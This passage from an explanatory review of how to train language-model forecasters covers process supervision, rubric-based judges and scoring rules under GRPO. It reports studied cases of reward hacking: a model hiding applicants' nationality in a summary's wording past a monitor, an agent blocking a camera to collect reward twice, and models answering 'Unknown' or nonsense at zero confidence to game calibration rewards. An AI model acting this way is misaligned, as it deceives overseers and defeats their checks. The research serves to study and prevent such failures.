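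In the second environment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The team constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's wording, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality. In the third environment, a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

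These demonstrations use artificial settings. In the programming task, for instance, the team told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In a follow-up on the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's approval with a score from letting a frozen model finish the task, and the hidden signals came back. This matters for anyone designing a process reward, because approval that depends on outcomes brings back the problem it was supposed to prevent.

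MONA protects against cheating that takes several steps, but not against a single step that looks better to the overseer than it is. A forecast with its rationale is usually a single step, so a model that reads a fixed set of articles and writes one answer can still learn to make that answer look better than it is. MONA might help with a forecasting agent that searches for hours.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an Alignment Forum essay, expects that the model's explanations would gradually become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where the auditor cannot check. The essay also distinguishes two ideas called process-based supervision. Ought wants to limit how much hidden computation happens between the steps people can see. In the version from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a model may think privately for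 five hours before it proposes a step, provided it has no contact with the outside world. Grading a finished rationale is closer to Karnofsky's version, since the grade covers what the model wrote and the model may have reached its forecast some other way.

According to the essay, this training would also make advanced systems perform much worse, because the model never learns from the results of its actions. Farquhar and colleagues agree that performance may suffer. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

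### How a judge would grade a forecast

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose grading a forecaster's reasoning as a supplement to outcome rewards. The judge could be a language model, or a reward model trained on experts' choices to predict which of two rationales an expert would prefer. They argue that a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem almost always needs sound steps, while a forecaster can earn rewards without them. They worry mainly about overfitting, when a model learns the answers to its training questions and makes extreme forecasts without finding evidence for them.

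Judges usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. For the question of whether the United States would drop its tariffs on India by March 1, it might look like this:

| Criterion | What earns the marks | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Counting how often governments dropped similar tariffs within six weeks | The count, but only partly whether the cases are similar |
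| Evidence for and against | Giving reasons to expect a deal and reasons to expect none | Whether both sides appear |
| Source quality | Relying on official statements and quoting them correctly | The quotations, against the articles |
| Updating | Saying how far the evidence moves the forecast from the base rate | The direction and the arithmetic, but rarely the size |
| Final probability | Giving a number that follows from the argument | Large mismatches only |

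*Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual way to turn such a rubric into a reward. A judge model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and replies True or False. The answer earns the criterion's weight if the reply is True and nothing otherwise. Adding these up gives

R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ,

where each w is a weight and each z is 1 for True and 0 for False. If four rationales score 9, 6, 6 and 3, their GRPO advantages before any rescaling are +3, 0, 0 and −3, and they stay the same whether the question later resolves Yes or No.

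A judge can also score each step of the reasoning separately, which addresses a weakness of outcome rewards. As Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a single result gives little information about which search or argument helped. If a careful rationale contains a misreading of one article, step scores can discourage the misreading and reinforce the rest.

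Grading reasoning with a model is cheap. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from forecasting tournaments for about $400. GPT-4o checked each rationale for a list of reasoning patterns, giving 0 if a pattern was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clear. At that price, grading eight answers to each of the 7,076 training questions that Turtel and colleagues used would also cost about $400.

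Model judges can also agree closely with human ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had people and models grade forecasts of 170 events on a scale of 1 to 5 for the sources used, the evidence extracted, how the forecaster weighed it, the treatment of uncertainty and the step to final probabilities. The human and model grades differed by 0.42 points on average, and at least 94% of the human grades were within one point of the model's. This shows that a model can stand in for a human grader on this rubric, but not that either can recognize an accurate forecast. The agreement is also less impressive if most rationales deserved similar grades. Yang and colleagues used the grades to evaluate models and did not train on them, so the forecasters had no chance to learn what earns a high grade.

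### Why the best report is the judge's probability

Suppose the judge privately thinks the event has probability j and takes off marks for forecasts far from it. A report of p then earns

R(p) = −(p − j)².

This is highest when p = j, and the forecaster's credence, q, does not appear in the formula. If the judge believes 5% and the forecaster believes 20%, an honest report loses 0.0225 and a report of 5% loses nothing. Under the Brier score, the forecaster would lose 0.0225 more, on average, by reporting 5% than by reporting 20%.

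The forecaster usually doesn't know j. If it expects the judge's probability to be m on average, its expected penalty is

E[(p − j)²] = (p − m)² + Var(j),

so it should report m. It is now forecasting the judge. Its own credence matters only as evidence of what the judge will think, which may be good evidence if both read the same articles and poor evidence if the forecaster has noticed something the judge would miss. As with the Brier score, the model need not know any of this. Training makes answers near j more likely, and no later event corrects them.

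If the judge grades only the rationale, R does not depend on p. Reports of 5%, 20% and 90% earn the same marks when they follow the same text, so the forecaster has no incentive to report an honest or accurate number. Training can still change the number by accident. If the model's most thorough rationales tend to end at 40% and its short ones at 20%, a judge who likes thoroughness makes forecasts of 40% more common, because GRPO reinforces the whole answer, including the number. Reasoning that looks better may not improve the number either. When Yang and colleagues prompted models to set out their reasoning in a structured form, Brier scores changed by less than 0.02 in either direction, which the team considered insignificant. They tested prompting rather than training, but the result suggests that a model can improve its explanation without making its forecast more accurate.

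A rubric can require the forecast probability to follow from the written rationale. The model then scores best by reporting whatever probability the judge would draw from that rationale. This rules out careless mismatches between the two, but a model that can argue well for both 5% and 40% can earn full marks for either.

### When this does no harm

Copying the judge is useful when the judge knows more. If comparable events happen 20% of the time, a small model that would have said 50% is better off learning to say 25% from a stronger one. How long the judge's help remains worth having depends on how many similar events the developer can observe. The average of n outcomes, from events that each have probability q, has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n. A judge who is always off by b has a squared error of b² however many questions there are. The outcomes become the better guide once

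n > q(1 − q)/b².

For events with a 20% chance, 16 outcomes are as informative as a judge who is off by 10 percentage points. Matching a judge who is off by 2 percentage points takes 400 outcomes. For some kinds of events, such as US presidential elections, there will never be 400 comparable cases.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating prediction-market prices. Prices were better training labels than outcomes when similar events were rare, but worse when such events were common. They also warned that a model trained only on market prices, which makes the market its judge, would find it hard to beat the market. The model would also learn the market's mistakes, which Xu and colleagues attribute to thin trading, herding and traders' own errors.

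Grading also does little harm when the judge can check a reasoning step directly. A judge with no opinion about tariffs can still find that a quotation is false, that an article appeared after the forecast date, or that two probabilities add up to 110%. A forecaster cannot earn marks on these checks by guessing what the judge believes. But the checks cannot verify the prediction. Xu and colleagues point out that, before the question resolves, such checks can only reject malformed answers and inconsistent rationales.

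The harm comes when the judge grades by opinion and is less accurate than the forecaster, which becomes more likely as forecasters improve.

### The mathematics experiments

Much of the early evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems. One version learned only from final answers, and another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. The team also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was correct.

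| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Complete solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, then a reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Complete solutions, then a reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Supervising the steps barely changed how often the model got the right answer, but it made the reasoning behind right answers much more reliable. In one faulty solution, the model correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days after writing that there are "2 days in a day". The rates of faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if only one did.

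The reward model in the table was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. Checking the steps was apparently the easiest way for it to predict whether an answer was right. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model reduced faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%, close to the 3.8% reached by training on human step labels.

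A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision could also produce more correct answers. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to harder problems. They used these to train a reward model built on GPT-4, which then picked the best of many attempts by a separate model. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

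The two GPT-4 reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and process supervision did better again. They attribute this to step labels showing where the first mistake is, while a final-answer label shows only that there was one somewhere. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers because a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appears with more step labels.

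### From proofs to probabilities

These results support Ought's general idea, but they transfer poorly to forecasting. One solution that Lightman and colleagues show goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who knows algebra can confirm that step without knowing the final answer.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 20% base rate for dropping the tariffs, then reads an article reporting that the two governments have opened talks. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its starting odds of 1 to 4 by how much more common such talks are before a tariff is dropped than when it stays. If talks are twice as common before a tariff is dropped, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. If they are four times as common, the odds are even, or 50%. A judge can confirm that the talks took place and that the arithmetic is right, but cannot tell from the article whether the multiplier should be two or four.

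Small disagreements of this kind add up. Suppose a rationale cites five independent pieces of evidence, and the judge would accept multiplying the odds by anything from one to two for each. A forecaster who starts at 20% can then end anywhere between 20% and 89% with every step accepted. Unlike the correct steps of a proof, which guarantee its conclusion, reasonable steps in a forecast can lead to very different probabilities.

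The mathematics graders also had answers to work from. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a full reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. A judge of an open forecasting question has neither, and telling the judge how a resolved question turned out would make the grade depend on the outcome. Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far their results would generalize to other fields.

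Experiments on people also suggest that rewarding judged reasoning has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Holding them accountable for their process improved judgments in simpler tasks, where each cue counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Political forecasting often resembles the complex tasks, since talks between two governments mean something different before an election than after it. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied forecasting itself and found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits.

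A judge could check the size of an update with the right records. With records of how a few hundred earlier trade talks ended, for example, the judge could decide between two and four by counting. But those records are resolved outcomes, the kind of evidence that process supervision was supposed to replace. For questions about the next thirty years, the closest available records may come from events that are not very similar.

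## Do proper scoring rules still produce honest probabilities in reinforcement learning?

A proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast earns the best average score. Reinforcement learning updates the model after each batch of outcomes, so the guarantee holds in training only if those updates together raise the average score. The standard form of GRPO breaks this condition because it divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which can favor an overconfident forecast over an honest one.

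### How dividing by the standard deviation favors overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model forecasts it twice, once at 0.7 and once at 0.9. The table compares the two forecasts under the Brier score.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
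| Advantage of 0.9, no division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the two rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Advantage of 0.9 after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, 0.9 gains a little when the event happens and loses four times as much when it doesn't. The losses outweigh the more frequent gains, so training makes 0.9 less likely. The division removes this difference in size. In a group of two, the higher-scoring report always gets +1 and the other −1. The report of 0.9 scores higher seven times in ten, so its average advantage is +0.4.

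By the same arithmetic, a report of 0.99 scores better than one of 0.9 seven times in ten. Training therefore pushes reports toward 1 for events that are more likely than not and toward 0 for events that are less likely than not. This is worse than rewarding the model for being on the right side of 50%, which would treat 0.7 and 1.0 equally.

In larger groups, the effect depends on how far apart the answers are. The earlier tariff example had reports of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and a 20% chance of Yes. There the honest report of 0.2 had the highest average advantage. After the division, 0.1 edges ahead of it, by 0.449 to 0.447. The distortion grows as training makes the model's answers more alike. Suppose they all lie close to some value p. A small difference between two reports then changes the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − p if the event happens and in proportion to p if it doesn't. The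 standard deviations have the same proportions, so dividing by them makes the model learn as if the odds of the event were

apparent odds = true odds × p/(1 − p).

If the true probability is 0.7 and the reports cluster around 0.7, the apparent odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. Once the reports have moved to 84%, the apparent probability is about 93%, and it keeps rising. Switching to another smooth strictly proper score does not help, because the rewards of all such scores change in the same proportions.

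The remedy is to leave out the division. Subtracting the group's average is harmless because it shrinks every expected advantage by the same proportion (one eighth in a group of eight, since each answer's own reward counts toward the average) and leaves their order unchanged.

### Experiments with and without the division

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained the same models with and without dividing by the standard deviation. They also tried PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The reward was the log score in every case.

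The paper's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes answers. In place of a language model, it trained a table that stored, for each category, the probability of answering 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Standard GRPO drove the table's answer to 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 50% and to 0.99 for every category above it. The calibration error was 0.239. This is close to the expected error, since true rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, which is 24 points below the table's answer of 99%. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the error was 0.002.

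In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biology experiments. Each question asked whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and the test used genes that the model had not seen perturbed in training. GRPO's calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO had errors of 0.038 and 0.040. All four versions gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% for 67 or 68% of the questions, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

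The figure of 0.292 is for standard GRPO when training continues without intervention. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four versions at the point in training where the other three did best on validation questions, but standard GRPO's validation reward had started to fall early on. A developer who stopped training when the reward began to fall would have had a less overconfident model.

Their explanation matches the arithmetic above. In simulations with a true probability of 0.7, standard GRPO estimated the advantages almost correctly when the model's answers were spread evenly over the scale. When the answers clustered around 0.7, it overestimated the advantages of higher answers, and the error grew as the answers became more extreme. The pair found the same pattern in calculations with the Brier score, but trained models only on the log score.

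A few months earlier, Turtel and colleagues had trained a model on the Brier score in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The share fell to 7.9% without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. An extreme forecast can be right, but a forecast of exactly 0 means that the event is impossible. The standard model answered 0.000 when asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and described the chance as "astronomically low".

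Lee and colleagues associate this drift toward 0% and 100% with too many passes over the training data. But the forecasters in that experiment saw each question only once, so the division is a better explanation for their drift.

Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. The developers added penalties for unreadable text and trained on the larger set of 110,000 questions, which made these failures rarer. The model trained with GRPO without the division then had a calibration error of 0.054 on the Polymarket test, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market.

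OpenForecaster's developers also left the division out. In their August 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best report is a compromise between the honest probability and the one the original model would have given.

Models that compute a probability directly, without writing out their reasoning, can avoid the problem entirely. Developers can use the score as an ordinary training loss and don't need to sample and compare answers. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) take this approach to routing legal documents in *Narrow Decision Models*, and note that it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling. If a model writes several hundred words before giving a probability, developers still need some way to reward that text.

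### Ranking forecasts by how close they came

Ranking forecasts instead of scoring them can also bring back the same flaw. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two small models forecast each of 9,427 Polymarket questions twice. They marked the forecast closer to the outcome as preferred, then trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one without using a numerical reward.

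If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 0.7 in 70% of comparisons. The team notes that the Brier score "naturally mitigates overconfidence" by penalizing large errors more. But a ranking keeps only the order of the errors, which squaring doesn't change, so a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

In DPO, the strength of the resulting preference depends partly on β, a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Given unlimited pairs in which one answer wins with odds of 7 to 3, the fully trained model multiplies its relative preference for that answer by (7/3)^(1/β). The team used β = 0.1, so the model's preference for 0.9 over 0.7 would grow by a factor of about 4,800. Training on a limited number of pairs produces a much smaller shift in the same direction.

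The trained models' forecasts became both bolder and more accurate. The Brier score of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model improved from 0.212 to 0.197, and that of Phi-4 from 0.221 to 0.200. Control models trained on the same pairs with random labels scored 0.212 and 0.214, so most of the gain came from the outcomes rather than the additional news. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196.

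After training, the DeepSeek model gave the true answer a probability above about 78% on 32.8% of questions, up from 23.2%, and below about 29% on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way. Bolder forecasts probably helped because the untrained models had been too cautious, especially as the team collected the news only two weeks before each question resolved. Training stopped after four or five passes, when accuracy levelled off. The paper reports no calibration results, so it is unclear whether the models had already become overconfident. The only precaution was an instruction in Phi-4's prompt to check whether its probability was too confident.

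Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recognized this danger in an earlier project, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They generated 73,632 pieces of forecasting reasoning, kept only those whose forecast had a better Brier score than the human crowd's, and fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate a selection of these. A forecast beats the crowd on a single resolved question whenever it is closer to 0 or 1, whichever outcome happened to occur, and the team warned that selecting for this could cause overconfidence.

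Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.7 is right, and the model forecasts 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The selection keeps the forecasts of 0.8 when the event happens and the forecasts of 0.6 when it doesn't. The kept forecasts therefore average 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the model's original forecasts.

Halawi and colleagues discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast before using them as targets. In the example, this lowers the average target from 0.74 to 0.72. No target could be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast, so these precautions limited overconfidence by keeping the model close to the crowd, including where the crowd was wrong.

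### Questions where the model chooses the answer

On open-ended questions, the plain Brier score rewards a nonsense answer given with a confidence of 0 more than an uncertain but honest guess. If a guess has a probability s of being right and the model reports that probability, its expected reward is −s(1 − s). A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores −0.24 on average, while the nonsense answer scores 0. The confidence of 0 is also honest, since the model is certain that the nonsense answer is wrong.

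Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model honestly reports its probability s of being right, its expected reward becomes s − s(1 − s) = s², so it does best by naming the answer most likely to be right. OpenForecaster instead subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, which differs from RLCR only by a constant that GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's average.

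With the Brier score, a bonus of 1 for a right answer is just large enough to keep a nonsense answer from beating an honest guess. If a guess has probability s of being right and the model reports s as its confidence, a bonus of λ gives an expected reward of λs − s(1 − s). The slope at s = 0 is λ − 1, so with any smaller bonus, nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns more on average than a guess with a small chance of being right. With the log score, no finite bonus is enough. For example, with a bonus of 1, an honest guess needs about a 65% chance of being right before it beats nonsense.

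The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
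|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, training just the confidence and its explanation | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-trained model got 63% of answers right, but it lost all of that accuracy when it was trained further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When the team applied this training only to the part of the output that states and explains the confidence, the model kept its accuracy, but its calibration was worse than with RLCR.

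RLCR lost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated calibration error. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. On unfamiliar datasets, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training. RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's error on those datasets, but 0.21 is still large. It is the error of a model that says 80% and is right 59% of the time.

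Damani and colleagues also tested the log score in place of the Brier score. In a simple game, the model received up to five draws from a random process with five possible results and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The Brier version was correct 34.4% of the time, while the log version gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never correct. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the log version's accuracy was 59.5%. The incentive to give an invalid answer is strongest when the model is usually uncertain, as it was in the game.

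The same incentive can persist in a weaker form even with the bonus for correct answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, OpenForecaster's developers compared three rewards on questions about the news. The first rewarded only correct answers, which made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by giving every answer a confidence of 0. The second, which they call the Brier score, already includes the bonus and is equivalent to the RLCR reward. It improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. The third added another point for a correct answer. This reduced "Unknown" to about 4% of samples and raised accuracy further, with an equally good Brier score.

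A likely reason is that, under the RLCR reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown". Even when the guess is right, it earns only 0.0975. The extra point for a correct answer raises these figures to 0.0525 and 1.0975, so a rare success has a noticeable effect on training. The best answer and confidence report are the same under both rewards, but in practice the RLCR reward taught the model to answer "Unknown" to hard questions. For the yes-or-no questions in its final training run, the team used the Brier score alone.

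### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

If the training method optimizes the average score, every strictly proper score should lead to the same honest report. Turtel and colleagues tested how far this holds by training gpt-oss-120b separately on five such scores. Each version trained for 200 steps of 32 questions, with identical data and settings. They then drew five forecasts for each of the 965 test questions.

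The scores differ in how heavily they penalize a small error at different points on the scale. The Brier score penalizes reporting 12% instead of 10% exactly as much as reporting 52% instead of 50%. The log score penalizes errors more near 0 and 1. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the reported probability, so the penalty for a small error is almost three times as large at 50% as near 0 or 1. The other two scores come from a family based on the beta distribution. Beta(2,8) penalizes errors most around 12%, which suits questions that usually resolve No. Beta(8,8) penalizes errors most around 50%, where the penalty for a small error is about 1,300 times as large as for the same error at 10%.

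In the table, ranking is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training score | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
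| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five versions had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model. Four of them had similar scores, but the Beta(8,8) version improved much less and stayed almost as badly calibrated as before. An honest report is still optimal under Beta(8,8), but the reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. Most of these questions call for low forecasts, so the training signal toward honest reports was very weak on most of them.

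The team then used a method that splits an improvement in the Brier score into contributions from bias, information and noise, which two of its members, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped develop. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. The figures below are the method's estimates, as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. A positive number means the change helped.

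| Training score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the improvement in every version. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests they had largely learned that events in this kind of question usually don't happen. Learning this makes their probabilities more accurate, but it is simpler than learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier and Beta(8,8) versions learned the most about individual events, while the log version became more consistent.

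Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, so it helps more when a model has useful information but answers inconsistently. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the less consistent Brier version's score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log version's from 0.165 to 0.163. Someone who can ask only once may prefer the log version for its consistency.

Most of the differences in the order of the versions in these tables are fragile, because each version comes from a single training run. The team repeated the log and Brier versions three times with different random seeds. On average, the log version had a slightly better Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662), and the two tied on ranking. The log version also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 versus 0.066), though its worst run was less well calibrated than the Brier version's best. The difference in error types held up better across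 the three runs, with the Brier version again having more information and the log version less bias and noise. The estimated probability of each of these differences was above 99.9%.

Other differences between the versions could have contributed. The spherical version's answers averaged 363 tokens (word fragments) and the Beta(8,8) version's averaged 2,692, so the two used very different amounts of computation. The team used the same training settings for every score, and some scores might have done better with different ones. The experiment is good evidence that the choice among proper scores matters in a short training run, but not that any one of them is generally best.

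### What calibration shows about honesty

Good calibration does not guarantee honest reports. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 for half of its questions and 0.5 for the other half, and events in both groups happen as often as it expects. If it reports 0.7 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but none of its reports are honest. Under the Brier score, each report is 0.2 away from the model's credence, which adds an average of 0.04 to the penalty. Training on the Brier score therefore discourages this kind of dishonesty, which a calibration test would not detect.

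Accurate probabilities can also be uninformative. In the guessing game, the log-trained model had a calibration error of 0.00 because it gave invalid answers and correctly said they had no chance of being right. Its reports didn't indicate which result was most likely, which the Brier-trained model could often work out from the same draws.

Checking a model's answers against each other can expose problems that calibration tests miss. Damani and colleagues asked a model the same question several times and added up its confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so confidences that total more than 100% are incoherent and can't all be accurate. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than those of the model trained only for correctness.

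But a model can be well calibrated without having credences. The table of numbers that Bereket and Leskovec trained on artificial questions reached an error of 0.002, though it did no reasoning and held nothing anyone would call a belief. They also caution that their gene model's well-calibrated predictions do not necessarily mean that the text it wrote contains rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

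## Does well-judged reasoning go with accurate forecasts?

Grading a forecaster's reasoning can make its forecasts more accurate only if the judge rewards what makes them accurate. In human forecasting tournaments, thousands of people have entered probabilities along with their reasons, so researchers can check this by comparing those reasons with how the questions resolved.

### Sixty signs of good and bad reasoning

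*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* uses data from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning, called Explanation Quality Markers, and wrote down in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. They expected some to help, such as using past cases to work out a base rate, and others to hurt, such as looking only for evidence that supports one outcome. GPT-4o then scored 55,463 rationales for every pattern. The median rationale was 35 words long. The researchers dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared and used a regression to weight the rest by how well they predicted accuracy.

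The combined markers had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers measured accuracy against the median of the previous eleven forecasts on the same question. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, the correlation was 0.51. Their preregistered test compared the markers with older methods of text analysis, which had correlations of 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

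In a 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues built a classifier to detect whether a forecaster compares the question with similar past events, and found this habit to be among the strongest correlates of accuracy. In the new study, this classifier was still the best of the older measures, with a correlation of 0.28 across forecasters, but seven of the new markers did better.

On single forecasts, 23 of the markers had a clear correlation with accuracy, 21 of them in the direction the researchers predicted. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, and agreement between the rationale and the stated probability was the strongest sign of an accurate one. There were a few surprises. For example, the researchers expected "wallowing in uncertainty" to be a bad sign, but forecasters who did it more were slightly more accurate.

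The correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts mainly because luck averages out over many questions. Suppose luck accounts for nine tenths of the variance in single scores, and a marker correlates at 0.6 with skill. It then correlates with single scores at 0.6 × √0.1, or 0.19. If each forecaster answers 30 questions, the variance due to luck in their average score falls by a factor of 30, and the correlation rises to 0.6 × √(1/1.3), or 0.53.

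The higher correlation is useful for choosing whom to trust, but GRPO compares several answers by one model to one question. The correlation for single forecasts is more relevant to that comparison, and it is only 0.19. If grades and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-graded of two forecasts would also be the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

Even that correlation may be too high for one model's answers, because some of it comes from differences between people. A forecaster who usually reasons well will tend to write good rationales and make good forecasts, whether or not a particular rationale helped. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question and tried keeping only the best 10 or 20. Choosing people by their average marks improved the combined forecast, but choosing forecasts by their own marks helped little, especially when the researchers combined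 them by taking the median. A model's answers to one question all come from the same forecaster, so they can't be chosen by comparing forecasters' average marks.

### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

The markers were mainly good at finding bad forecasts. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups, from the worst-marked to the best. The worst group's Brier scores averaged 0.13 worse than the crowd's, but by the third group the gap was only 0.04. Brier scores improved by 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth, and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth. The pattern was similar for forecasters, although accuracy kept rising more noticeably among those with the best marks.

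A process reward based on these markers would therefore probably help most early in training, when it could teach a model to avoid overconfident forecasts and one-sided arguments. Once most of the model's rationales resembled those in the upper groups, higher marks would correspond to only slightly better accuracy.

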